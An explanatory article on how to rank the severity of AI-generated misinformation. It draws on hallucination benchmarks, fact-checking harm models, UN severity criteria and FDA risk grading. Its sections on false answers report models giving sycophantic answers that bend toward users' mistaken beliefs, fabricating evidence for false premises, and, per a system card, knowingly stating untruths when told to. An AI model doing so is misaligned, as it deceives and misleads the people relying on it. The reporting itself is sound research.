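# Severity of AI-generated misinformation and the role of reversibility in ranking harms

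## What AI-generated misinformation is and how it comes to cause harm

AI-generated misinformation is false or misleading text, images, audio or video that an AI system has made or altered. It includes a chatbot's wrong answer to a medical question and a fabricated recording of a politician. The harm it causes depends heavily on where it is used. A wrong figure for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol can lose a quiz team a point, but it can kill a patient if it is used on a hospital ward. People who set safety rules for AI systems therefore need a way to rank the harms. One proposal is to rank them partly by reversibility, which is how fully the people harmed can return to their earlier position, how much money and effort that takes, and how soon it can happen.

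### Intent, and why it fits AI badly

Misinformation is false or misleading information that people spread without intent to deceive. Disinformation is false or misleading information that its makers or spreaders know to be so. Definitions of disinformation vary at the edges: Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *False and Misleading Information*, an evidence summary for the UK's Government Office for Science, define it by intent to deceive in one place and by intent to harm in another. (A hoaxer who only wants attention meets one test and fails the other.)

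Researchers disagree about whether intent should matter when they assess harm. Baird and colleagues point out that motives are often impossible to establish, that they change as a story passes from its inventor to people who believe it, and that the audience suffers the harm either way. *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) likewise declines to draw a sharp line between misinformation and disinformation. By contrast, *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) argues that potential harm is hard to judge without knowing the intent, and gives the example of pandemic disinformation about vaccine safety, which disproportionately affected minority communities. Intent does affect who encounters a falsehood and how often, since a deliberate campaign picks its targets and keeps going, but it has less bearing on how severe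 the harm is for one person. A child who misses a vaccination is equally exposed whether the parent was misled by a lie or by an honest mistake.

AI output is harder to classify by intent, because it is unclear whether there is any. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary in its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) uses the case to argue that such errors are a borderline case of misinformation as scholars understand it, because the system predicts likely next words and has no beliefs or wish to mislead. Without that intent, a model's errors would count by default as misinformation rather than disinformation.

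Newer models complicate this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that the model complies more often than recent Claude models when its instructions call for a statement it knows is untrue, provided it expects the statement to do little damage. If that description is right, the model has something like knowledge that the statement is false, but at least part of the purpose belongs to whoever wrote the instructions. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by sorting risks according to whether a user or developer is trying to cause harm, which can be judged without settling what goes on inside the model. It puts "misinformation harms", such as bad medical or legal advice, in one category and malicious uses in another.

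### False answers and fabricated media

Chatbots are best known for producing falsehoods by inventing them, which researchers call hallucination. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on terms and entities that do not exist. The models explained such a term 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but failed only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, so they could often have caught the error. Failure rates varied widely between models, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Anyone can download these two models, and neither is near the frontier.

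The best models do much better in some fields. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test of conversations about stroke care, OpenAI's o3 gave nine hallucinated responses in the October 2025 round. In the June 2026 round, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and two other models gave none and made no critical mistakes. But better factual recall does not necessarily mean less guessing. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 came first in a test of factual recall but fifteenth on a companion measure of how well models avoid answering wrongly when they could decline. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

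Other false answers start with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to bend its answer towards what the user seems to think. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work that traces it partly to training, because human raters preferred answers that agreed with them and the training rewarded what raters preferred. The paper's own experiment measured the effect of the user's disagreement ("I think you are wrong") separately from the effect of the answer the user proposed. On short factual questions, the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect. Models seem most likely to change their answers when they are unsure. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), with step-by-step reasoning switched on, 56.1% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers changed to the user's wrong answer, as did 39.8% of Doubao's.

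A user can also build the mistake into the question without stating it as an opinion, and the model can fail to object. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, took about 13,000 claims from health, science and general knowledge and phrased each at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. They focused on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models left 26–42% of the false claims unchallenged overall, and 37–70% at the strongest phrasing. The researchers read 240 failures by two of the models and found fabricated evidence in about 12%, nearly always where the user had asked for a written piece. The tests date from December 2025 and used models such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the rates may be out of date. In law, *Legal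 Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that when people without a lawyer describe their case in lay terms or through popular legal myths, a model may base its advice on the myth.

Synthetic images, audio and video are the other main source. They include deepfakes, which show real people saying or doing things they never said or did. Baird and colleagues analysed briefings from European fact-checkers and put AI-generated content at 16% of their caseload in 2025–26, after a move from novelty images to cloned voices and synthetic political speeches. Fact-checkers choose what to check, so this figure is weak evidence of how common AI-generated content is in everything that circulates. Much of this material begins as disinformation and becomes misinformation once people who believe it pass it on, so studies of circulating AI content usually mix the two.

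Chatbot answers also differ from synthetic media in who sees them. A deepfake generally needs an audience, and people in that audience may object, whereas a chatbot's answer is seen only by the person who asked for it, who may be about to act on it.

### From output to consequence

A false output causes harm only when somebody believes it and acts on it. Harm here means a real injury to the interests of a person, a group or a society, beyond holding a false belief.

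*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes a test in which two small models answered an exam question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time. The question was about a woman 28 weeks pregnant with fever and joint pain, who was being tested for Lyme disease. One model changed its answer when the order changed. The other chose tetracycline every time, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, even though amoxicillin was also an option. A doctor who asked twice would probably notice the first model's inconsistency, but would be reassured by the second model's repeated answer.

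Suppose a doctor does consult the second model. Harm then takes four steps, and the process can be stopped at each one: the model names tetracycline (output), the doctor accepts the answer (belief), the doctor prescribes the drug and the patient takes it (action), and the drug injures her or the child (consequence).

At the output, the model could decline to answer, or a second system could check the answer against a reliable source. However, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested methods for making models reject false premises and found that they consistently lowered accuracy on questions with sound premises. The fact-checking step tended to reject whatever it could not verify. Overall accuracy fell on a realistic mix of questions.

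The doctor may not believe the misinformation. Baird and colleagues cite a review of 64 randomised trials in which exposure to health misinformation damaged people's knowledge, attitudes or intentions in 49% of cases. They add that people are hard to persuade of things that conflict with what they already believe. This resistance gives some protection against invented facts, but none against sycophancy, where the model agrees with a false belief the user already holds.

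When someone tries to act on the misinformation, a pharmacist may query the prescription. Checks like this work when somebody carries them out, and even well-resourced professionals skip them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* notes hallucinations in court filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026.

Once the patient has taken the drug, there may or may not be time to stop the course and treat her. Reversibility matters at this last link because the outcome depends on what kind of injury has occurred and how soon someone notices it.

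The chain also helps distinguish three quantities that people tend to confuse. Reach is how many people, or which people, a false statement gets to. Likelihood is the probability that the harm happens. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 doctors get the tetracycline answer, 10% of them believe it, half of those prescribe the drug, and one in five of the patients is injured.

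1,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 injured patients

The reach is 1,000 doctors and the likelihood of injury is 1% per answer, so the expected number of injured patients is ten. A pharmacy check that catches half the resulting prescriptions lowers the likelihood to 0.5% and the expected number to five. Severity stays the same, because each injured patient is hurt just as badly as before.

Evidence on the harm of misinformation is patchy because a researcher has to establish every link between a falsehood and an injury, and the belief and action in between often leave no record. Baird and colleagues call demonstrating causal links at scale a central policy challenge, and expect personalised AI output to make it harder.

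### The Berkeley proposal

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) gave the idea of ranking these harms by context and reversibility its current form. The paper comes from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley. It grew out of a commitment 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would count as intolerable. The Berkeley group held a roundtable that November, published a draft the same month and collected criticism at a workshop in December. The draft covered only capabilities that malicious users could exploit. The February 2025 version also covers harm from ordinary use, and one of its three case studies deals with misinformation in the narrow sense, which excludes intent to deceive.

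The case study distinguishes generating misinformation from causing harm with it. Raman and colleagues argue that estimating the risk requires separate estimates of how likely a model's output is to contain misinformation and how likely that misinformation is to lead to some undesired impact. They contrast a model that helps somebody write fiction, where false statements pose no such risk, with a model that informs legal decisions or is built into a social media platform, where its output can spread fast. Most of the steps leading to harm happen outside the model, so testing the model alone cannot measure the harm.

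Whether fiction is misinformation depends on the context in which it is used, and that context can change. A story about microscopic bees was harmless as an April Fool's joke but became misinformation when a search engine repeated it on a page where people expect facts.

Raman and colleagues claim, based on this distinction, that the severity of misinformation depends on the context of use: who uses the output, for which decision, how much they rely on it, and how likely it is to be checked. They compare two models with similar error rates, one giving houseplant care instructions and the other giving healthcare recommendations. The healthcare errors can do far more damage, so the paper recommends stricter limits for sensitive uses.

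The paper then adds that irreversible impacts should generally count as more severe than reversible ones, "all other things being equal". It states this in a couple of sentences and does not argue for it. The qualifier is important because it limits the comparison to harms that match in other respects, such as the same injury in two patients, only one of whom will heal. The principle therefore doesn't imply that killing a houseplant through bad advice is worse than a patient taking the wrong drug, even though the plant's death is irreversible and the patient may recover completely after a miserable week in hospital.

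Three questions remain open. What does the context change when the same false answer is given in a clinic instead of a greenhouse? What counts as irreversible, when savings, health and reputations recover to different degrees and at different speeds? Where should a developer or regulator draw the line beyond which a model may not answer or a product may not be sold?

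## What severity measures, and why it is not the same as falsity or reach

Ranking harms by severity requires deciding what makes one harm worse than another. The United Nations' definition of severity, written for companies whose activities may hurt people, includes reversibility.

### The United Nations definition of a severe harm

In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of 31 principles for states and companies. They have no legal force of their own. Under the official commentary, the severity of a harm depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character". *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN's guide to interpreting the principles, defines each term.

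Scale is how grave the harm is for the people who suffer it, so a death has a greater scale than a rash, although most people use "scale" for the number affected. Scope is the number of people harmed, including those harmed later, for instance by the delayed effects of pollution. Irremediability is any limit on restoring those people to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before the harm. Money counts only as far as it can do that, so a refund can restore somebody who lost £200 by following bad tax advice, but not somebody who lost a kidney. The UNGP Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact*, a short definition for companies that report on the principles, describes irremediability by how easily people could be restored to their earlier position, which makes it a matter of degree.

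Scope is easy to confuse with reach. In the hypothetical tetracycline case, the answer reached 1,000 doctors, but its scope was ten patients.

Just one of the three characteristics can be enough to make a harm severe, although the UN notes that graver and more widespread harms are often harder to remedy as well. Suppose a chatbot recommends a wrong dose that kills one patient. A rule that required all three characteristics would exclude the death because only one person died, and a rule that averaged them would lower its severity rating for the same reason. Or suppose a benefits office uses a chatbot that gives 50,000 claimants the wrong form, and each waits an extra week for money that then arrives in full. No claimant suffers a grave or permanent injury, but the harm could still be severe because it affects so many people.

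Taken literally, the rule would seem to count the loss of a holiday photograph as severe on irremediability alone if advice led somebody to delete the only copy. The UN avoids most such cases because its definition covers only harms to human rights. It also treats severity as relative, so a company compares each harm with the others it might cause. This works for ranking harms but does not set a threshold for severity, so a developer who wants one has to set it by other means.

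### Why likelihood is a separate question

Conventional risk assessment combines how bad an event would be with how probable it is. Under United Nations guidance, severity carries more weight than probability where human rights are at risk, and a low probability alone cannot justify giving less priority to preventing a severe harm. But a company that ignored probability would have to put every conceivable death ahead of injuries that happen every day, and under the guidance probability can help determine the order in which a company deals with potential harms.

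An assessor has to estimate probability separately from severity, whatever weight it gets, or they may count it twice. Suppose a hospital scores the severity of harms from 1 to 100, gives a fatal overdose 100, and estimates a 1% chance that its chatbot will cause one this year.

100 × 0.01 = 1

An assessor who thinks "that will hardly ever happen" might mark the severity down to 1 before multiplying.

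1 × 0.01 = 0.01

The second figure understates the risk a hundredfold, because the assessor has discounted the overdose twice for being unlikely.

Separating likelihood from severity is also useful in practice, because hospitals reduce them by different means. A pharmacist who checks prescriptions makes an overdose less likely, while an antidote on the ward makes it less damaging.

### From a false claim to a harm

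The UN definition starts from a harm, but fact-checkers often can't tell whether a false claim will lead to one, and they have to guess every day when they decide which claims to check. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a former journalist who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, developed a method for judging this by studying 250 cases of false or misleading information. *Fake News* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2025) describes the method at book length, and *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) gives a shorter account.

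He counts as harm only an injury to somebody's interests that others can verify. A false belief or a passing moment of fear or anger does not qualify. He treats a claim as potentially harmful only if it passes two tests. Earlier research must show that claims of the same kind have caused or contributed to such harm, and evidence about this claim, its audience and its setting must show that the conditions for harm exist now. The first test guards against speculation, but it is a weakness when applied to AI, because earlier research will not have documented a new kind of harm.

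For the second test, a fact-checker works through three questions in order.

**Would believing the claim give somebody a substantively false understanding?** The answer depends less on the number of errors than on what a believer would end up thinking. A news report may name the wrong type of aircraft in a crash and still leave readers with a correct idea of what happened, why, and how many people died. Cunliffe-Jones calls such a report narrowly inaccurate. A report that a healthy person has died is substantively false, and so is a set of correct statements taken out of context in a way that misleads.

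How many people must believe a false claim before it does damage depends on the type of harm. In 2016 many thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, which held that powerful people were abusing children in the cellar of a Washington pizza restaurant. The attack on the restaurant took only one believer, whereas a consumer boycott that hurts a large company needs thousands. Fact-checkers look for signs of belief in comments, reactions and behaviour. If they find none, they estimate how credible the claim is from how plausible it is, how easy it is to take in, how often people have heard it, what emotions it stirs and where it appears to come from.

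Misinformation can cause harm without anyone believing it. Cunliffe-Jones found cases in which clickbait spread a computer virus, bureaucratic procedures incorporated false numbers, and false claims damaged the mental health of people already traumatised by earlier events. These cases are exceptions to the chain from output through belief to action. The false numbers are the most relevant to AI systems, since software can pass a wrong figure into an official record without anyone considering whether it is true.

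The severity of a false claim depends partly on whether the people who believe it can act on it in a harmful way, and whether they want to. In 2026 many people in Hong Kong believed false claims about the health benefits of unpasteurised milk. The milk is dangerous, but shops there do not sell it, so the claims had little potential for harm. The fact-checker also considers whether believers might act later if they keep hearing the claim.

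Fact-checkers use the answers mainly to decide whether a claim could do real harm, before they judge how severe that harm would be. In some cases the answers also help them estimate how many people would suffer, how badly and for how long.

The method takes skill to use. Three fact-checking organisations tried it for six months in 2024 and assessed 100 false claims. Two doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison independently studied the trial and found that the method helped fact-checkers notice harms they had missed and drop trivial claims quickly, but that applying it accurately and consistently across people and organisations "poses a challenge". CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* quotes their study. CAMRI is the University of Westminster research institute where Cunliffe-Jones is a visiting researcher.

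### What the method found in AI-generated content

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, applied the method to AI content. It used 112 fact checks that Full Fact had published between January 2025 and March 2026 about items that AI had, or might have, generated or altered. Internet users had seen these items tens of millions of times. About half of the items misrepresented what a prominent politician had said or done, often with a cloned voice announcing a policy that did not exist.

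The researchers judged 94 of the 112 items substantively false and 18 narrowly inaccurate. They found that 46 of the 112 could cause or contribute to a specific harm. The other 66 had little or no potential to do so, for the reasons in this table.

| Why the item had little or no potential for specific harm | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It was only narrowly inaccurate | 17 | Image of Nicolás Maduro in US custody |
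| Acting on it would have had no serious consequence | 19 | Image of a supercar that survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | Video of a cruise ship dumping sewage |
| Believers lacked the means or the motive to cause harm | 6 | Video of Hurricane Melissa |

The Maduro image shows how little it can matter that a picture is fake. Somebody used AI to make it in January 2026, and the Venezuelan president's clothes did not match those in verified photographs. But US forces really had seized him and taken him to the United States. Anyone who acted on the fake would probably have done the same after seeing a genuine photograph.

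By contrast, the supercar image was substantively false, because the car it showed standing intact among the fires of January 2025 did not exist. Yet it is hard to think of anything harmful a person would do because they believed it. The researchers make a similar point about fake pictures of Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, in a hospital bed. Sunak was not facing an election, so the worst likely outcome was that someone would send him an unnecessary get-well card. If he had been running for office, the same pictures might have changed votes.

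The Hurricane Melissa video passed the earlier checks because many viewers thought it was real. Most of them lived far from the storm's path through Jamaica in 2025, so they had no decision to make about their own safety. A false forecast that reached a few hundred people on the Jamaican coast could have done far more damage.

View counts are a poor guide to harm. Twenty-two of the items had at least a million views, and more than half of those had little or no potential for specific harm, compared with 59% of the whole sample. The most popular items therefore do not seem to have been very different from the rest, although 22 is too few to be sure. The cruise ship video had more than 1.8 million views, but the comments were overwhelmingly sceptical.

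A false claim that reaches few people can still do serious harm if one of them has the power to act on it. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues give the example of Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist who argued in an academic journal that HIV does not cause AIDS. Very few South Africans had heard of the theory in 2000, but President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy with disastrous results. AI can mislead officials too. In January 2026 the chief of West Midlands Police apologised after the force relied on an AI error to justify a ban on fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv.

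The 46 items with potential for harm include a fake article in which the financial expert Martin Lewis appeared to promote a cryptocurrency platform, and a video in which a cloned health expert recommended menopause supplements. They also include an image of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital. The image had more than 1.7 million views and could have contributed to violence against migrants.

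These results do not measure severity. The researchers identified 78 possible consequences of the 46 items and estimated who would suffer from each. One would affect a particular person, eight individuals in general, ten a specific group, and 39 a large part of society or all of it. They could not tell in the other 20 cases. These figures describe scope in the UN sense, but the researchers give no comparable breakdown of how grave the harms would be or whether anyone could repair them. A scam that empties a pensioner's savings therefore counts the same as a fake announcement that makes many people slightly more hostile to climate policy.

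The sample also limits what the percentages mean. Full Fact chooses claims partly because they might hurt people or are spreading widely, so 41% probably overestimates the share of AI-generated falsehoods in general that could do specific harm. It is also unclear how much of the sample AI produced. Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in 33 cases and almost certain in another 13, but it described the rest less confidently, and some of those may have been the work of a human editor or impersonator. Only two of the 112 items contained text from a chatbot, so the study provides little evidence about the wrong answers people get in private.

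The researchers found that the conditions for harm were present but did not measure whether harm followed, which they say would take further research. For example, they judged that a fake image of Arsen Ostrovsky, who was injured in the Bondi Beach shooting of December 2025, could have triggered enough abuse to damage his health, but they had no evidence that it did. To keep their judgements consistent, they reviewed the team's findings against a common standard. This addresses disagreement within the team, but another team might still reach different answers. Cunliffe-Jones, who designed the method, also led the study, and he wants independent researchers to compare the predictions with what happens.

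### FABLE and the problem of adding things up

Fact-checkers also use tests that mix severity with other considerations. Sehat, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation as a Harm*, interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers from 15 countries about how they choose claims. All 23 prioritised claims that could lead to physical harm. Few had a system for choosing claims, and most relied on their own judgement and conversations with colleagues.

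The researchers combined these answers with earlier work to make FABLE, a questionnaire with five dimensions:

- **Fragmentation:** whether the claim weakens trust between groups or in institutions over time.
- **Actionability:** whether it pushes people towards directly harmful action, for instance by publishing somebody's address.
- **Believability:** how convincing it is to a particular community.
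- **Likelihood of spread:** how many people and places it may get to.
- **Exploitativeness:** whether it preys on fear or on vulnerable groups such as children and the elderly.

FABLE measures urgency, which is broader than severity because it also includes spread, which is about reach, and believability, which mostly affects how likely the harm is. Fact-checkers have good reason to combine these with severity, because they have limited time and want to use it where a correction will help most. Some told the interviewers that they leave a false claim alone while few people have seen it, since a correction would only publicise it. That is sensible, but it doesn't make the claim any less dangerous to the few who believe it.

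The same feature makes FABLE a bad fit for chatbots. When a chatbot recommends a fatal dose to one user in a private conversation, there are no followers and almost no spread, so the advice would rank low on that dimension.

Sehat and colleagues deliberately avoid a single score. They compare a post claiming that women who take a COVID-19 vaccine cannot get pregnant with a political candidate's accusation that a rival committed sexual assault. Both may spread widely, and neither contains a call to action. The vaccine claim may be more believable, while the accusation may do more to fragment society. Which claim ranks first depends on how an organisation weighs those dimensions, and on whether it cares more about physical harm or about damage to reputations and democratic processes. A fact-checker can usually tell which of two similar claims has spread further, but share counts do not determine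 how much reputational damage is as bad as a given physical harm. The researchers leave that choice to policy and expert consensus, except where physical danger is imminent. One expert who reviewed the questionnaire warned against adding the dimensions together.

The UN definition has a similar gap. It requires a judgement of how grave a harm is but provides no way to weigh, say, privacy against health. It does include irremediability, though, while none of the five FABLE dimensions covers whether anyone can undo the damage.

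Researchers also disagree about what counts as harm. Sehat and colleagues start from the view that all misinformation is harmful to some degree. Cunliffe-Jones does not count a false belief as a harm in itself, although he accepts that every substantively false claim adds a little to the gradual loss of public trust in information. His narrower definition is more useful for ranking, because a harm common to all false claims gives no basis for ranking one above another. FABLE has had less testing than his method. Four experts gave feedback on the questionnaire, and its designers say that this validation "is not robust".

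### Whether researchers overstate the harms

Both methods assume that false claims sometimes change what people do. Researchers have disagreed about how often this happens ever since the 2016 elections of Donald Trump in the United States and Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines drew them to the subject. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe three positions.

Some researchers think misinformation strongly influences opinion and behaviour. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues include in this group a 2024 *Nature* article by Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, which argues that misinformation threatens democracy more than people might think. Others think it does little beyond giving people false beliefs. They include Ceren Budak and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* the same year that people misunderstand the harms of online misinformation. This view also draws on Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's analysis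 of 49 field experiments, which found that contact from election campaigns did little to persuade voters. That finding supports the sceptics only by analogy, because campaign contact is not the same thing as a false claim. The third position, on which the harm model depends, is that particular kinds of false information affect particular audiences in particular circumstances.

Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different things. An experiment usually measures the average effect on a group, and an average can miss something rare. Suppose one in a million believers in a conspiracy theory would attack a restaurant because of it. An experiment with 10,000 believers would have about a 1% chance of including such a person.

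10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01

The experiment's finding of no average effect on behaviour could be correct and still be useless for predicting the attack. Sceptics can fairly reply that if so many people believed in Pizzagate and only one of them attacked the restaurant, something besides the belief must explain why he did it. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues can accept this, because they count a claim as a cause of an outcome if the false belief was essential to it, even if other factors were also essential.

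This argument matters less for severity than it might seem. If Budak and colleagues are right, misinformation injures fewer people, and less often, than many fear. That would lower the likelihood and scope of harm but not the gravity of each injury. A child who catches measles after a missed vaccination is just as ill even if the average effect of misinformation is small.

Sceptics also point out that exaggeration does harm. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found in 2024 that alarmist talk about disinformation lowered people's satisfaction with democracy, and sceptical researchers add that it increases support for restricting free speech. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that disinformation can damage support for democracy. The study seems to fit the sceptics' case better, since the damage came from warnings about falsehoods, not the falsehoods themselves.

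The newest evidence on AI shows a rise in supply more clearly than a rise in harm. Claims with confirmed or suspected AI involvement made up 24% of Full Fact's checks during the study period, compared with 8% a year earlier. Fact-checkers are seeing more AI content, but a fake that nobody believes adds as much to the total as one used to empty someone's bank account. The 46 potentially harmful items cannot settle the dispute either, because the researchers counted an item only if earlier studies had linked similar claims to harm. Anyone who doubts those studies has the same reason to doubt the count.

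The reasonable level of doubt varies by subject. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues concede that long-term studies of slow changes in political attitudes are rare and difficult, and they rely heavily on one about British tabloids and Euroscepticism. The link is more direct in medicine. They cite research on HIV patients in Tanzania who sought a cure from a healer and then became less likely to keep taking the antiretroviral drugs that were controlling the virus.

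## How the context of use changes severity

Even in medicine, where a false claim can lead fairly directly to injury, the result depends on who receives the claim and what they do with it. A language model might write "The usual dose of methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis is 15 mg a day" while drafting a novel, helping with a student's essay, answering a nurse or filling in a prescription. People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, so someone who took 15 mg every day would get seven times the intended amount. That overdose can stop the bone marrow from making blood cells and kill the person.

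### The parts of context

"Context" is too vague to assess as it stands, so an assessor can break it into five parts: the decision at stake, how far the output settles that decision, what the user knows and how vulnerable the people affected are, how long it takes before somebody acts, and how likely somebody is to check the output. A 2025 guide from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, has a similar list: the intended user, the setting, the role of the output in a patient's care, the point in treatment when it arrives, and how far the software acts without a person. Under the guide, otherwise identical products with different contexts of use count as different devices.

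This is how the methotrexate sentence fares in the four settings.

| | Novel | Student's essay | Nurse's query | Automated prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision at stake | None | The student's mark | The dose for a patient on the ward | The dose for a patient at home |
| How far the output settles it | Not at all | Partly | Partly | Completely |
| Who relies on it | A reader, for entertainment | A student who is still learning | A trained nurse who may not know this drug | A patient who trusts the label |
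| Time before action | No action follows | Days | Minutes or hours | Hours or days |
| Chance of a check | Low, but it hardly matters | High, because somebody marks the essay | Fair, if a pharmacist reviews the ward's drugs | Low, unless somebody has built one in |

No setting is completely safe. A reader with arthritis might remember the dose from the novel, and the student might become a nurse. But the reader can check the label on their own tablets, and the student will learn from lecturers, textbooks and pharmacists long before being alone with a patient.

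The nurse's query is harder to judge. A nurse who works in rheumatology would spot the mistake at once, while one covering from another ward might not. IMDRF's guide suggests asking whether software lets new users do a task they would otherwise have left to somebody else. If the nurse used to ring the pharmacist with such questions and now asks a chatbot, the answer comes faster, but the nurse relying on it is the only person who checks it.

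With the automated prescription, two days may pass before the patient takes the first tablet. That is plenty of time to catch the error, but only if somebody checks the prescription.

The quality of a check matters too. A nurse might test an answer by asking the chatbot again. Ganesh and colleagues found that older, mostly small models changed their answers to more than half the questions in one medical benchmark when the prompt's layout changed, so a second try would expose many guesses. For errors a model repeats every time, like the tetracycline answer, the nurse needs a source outside the model, such as the hospital's drug reference book.

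Only some of these parts change severity. The decision at stake does, because it determines whether the worst outcome is a lost mark or a death. The patient's vulnerability does too, because the kidneys clear most methotrexate from the body, so the same overdose does more damage to someone whose kidneys are failing. Reliance, time and checking mainly change the likelihood of harm. If the nurse rejected the false dose 80% of the time and a pharmacist caught 90% of the remaining mistakes, the dose would reach the patient only 2% of the time, but the overdose would be just as harmful when it did.

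0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

Only 2% of the false answers would reach a patient, compared with 100% for prescription software that nobody checks. An overdose is therefore 50 times as likely with the software, though no more severe. Raman and colleagues conflate likelihood with severity when they say that severity depends on context. The difference matters in practice because a low likelihood can rise suddenly. If the pharmacist goes home at six, 20% of the false answers reach a patient from then on.

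Experts do not agree on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, so the IMDRF guide suggests setting it to 1. The assessor then assumes that the output is wrong and works out what would follow, which keeps severity separate from probability.

### Why a worse mistake calls for better evidence

A pharmacist who reads the methotrexate sentence in a novel will probably read on, but will look it up if it appears on a prescription, even if the evidence for it is the same. Philosophers of science defend this apparent inconsistency with the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

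Evidence about the world almost never amounts to proof, so anyone who accepts a claim has to decide that the evidence is good enough. How good it needs to be depends on what would happen if the claim were false. One website may be enough for someone writing a quiz question, but not for someone choosing a drug dose. Deciding how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement, so accepting even a purely factual claim involves one.

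Mouth ulcers in someone taking methotrexate can be an early sign of poisoning. If a chatbot raises a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary blood test, but if it fails to warn of real poisoning, the patient may die. When the stakes are this high, a chatbot should have strong evidence before recommending a dose, but should warn of possible poisoning even on quite weak evidence.

One objection is that this mixes facts and values, which science ought to keep apart. The correct dosing interval for methotrexate is a week, regardless of the stakes. On this view, a scientist (or a model) should report how probable a claim is and leave the decision to whoever bears the consequences. A model that tells the nurse "weekly, 97% sure" has made no value judgement, and the nurse can decide whether 97% is enough.

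Defenders of the argument can agree that stakes don't change the facts. Their claim concerns when to accept something as a fact, and reporting a probability doesn't avoid that decision. The 97% figure also rests on imperfect evidence, and someone had to decide that it was good enough to report. Before that, researchers had to decide which ambiguous illnesses to count as methotrexate poisoning and which incomplete records to exclude. A broad definition of poisoning produces false alarms and a narrow one misses cases, so the researchers' view of which error is worse may already have affected the number.

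There is also the practical difficulty that prescription software has to print a dose rather than a probability for the patient to consider.

The objectors are right to worry about wishful thinking. A company that would lose money if its dosing tool were unsafe has a motive to find the evidence of danger unconvincing. But the argument doesn't justify this, because the seriousness of a mistake can affect how much evidence someone should demand without being evidence that the claim is true or false. The objectors' division of labour also works reasonably well where a model's stated confidence is reliable and the user knows how to act on it.

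Any accuracy standard a developer sets implies a judgment about how severe errors are. A company that holds its model to the same error rate for novels and prescriptions is in effect treating errors in both as equally severe.

### How medical regulators grade context

Two official schemes turn this reasoning into a procedure. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, proposed one for AI models that drug companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) describes seven steps, and the first three deal with context. The company states the question that the model will help to answer. It then defines the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence the company will use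 alongside it. Finally, it assesses the model's risk from two ratings:

- **Model influence** is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence.
- **Decision consequence** is how much it would matter if the decision were wrong.

In one of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to pick out low-risk participants who can go home. Nothing else informs that choice, so the model's influence is high. The consequence of an error is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The model's risk is therefore high.

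Drug B is an injection that comes in vials, and a model inspects images of every vial to check whether it contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But staff also measure a sample from each batch by other means, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium.

The FDA tells companies to rate the consequence of a decision without considering how they use the model, so an extra check can lower the influence rating but not the consequence rating. Decision consequence differs slightly from severity, because the FDA asks companies to consider how likely the bad outcome is as well as how bad it would be.

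Riskier models should meet stricter performance criteria, and companies should tell the FDA more about them. The scheme sets no error rates and does not cover chatbots that advise patients or nurses, but it gives sensible results when applied by analogy to the methotrexate sentence. The consequence of a wrong dose is high in both the nurse's case and the prescription software's, but the software has more influence because nothing else contributes to the decision. The proposal seems to have stalled, as IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's guide last updated on 18 October, still describes it as a nonbinding draft.

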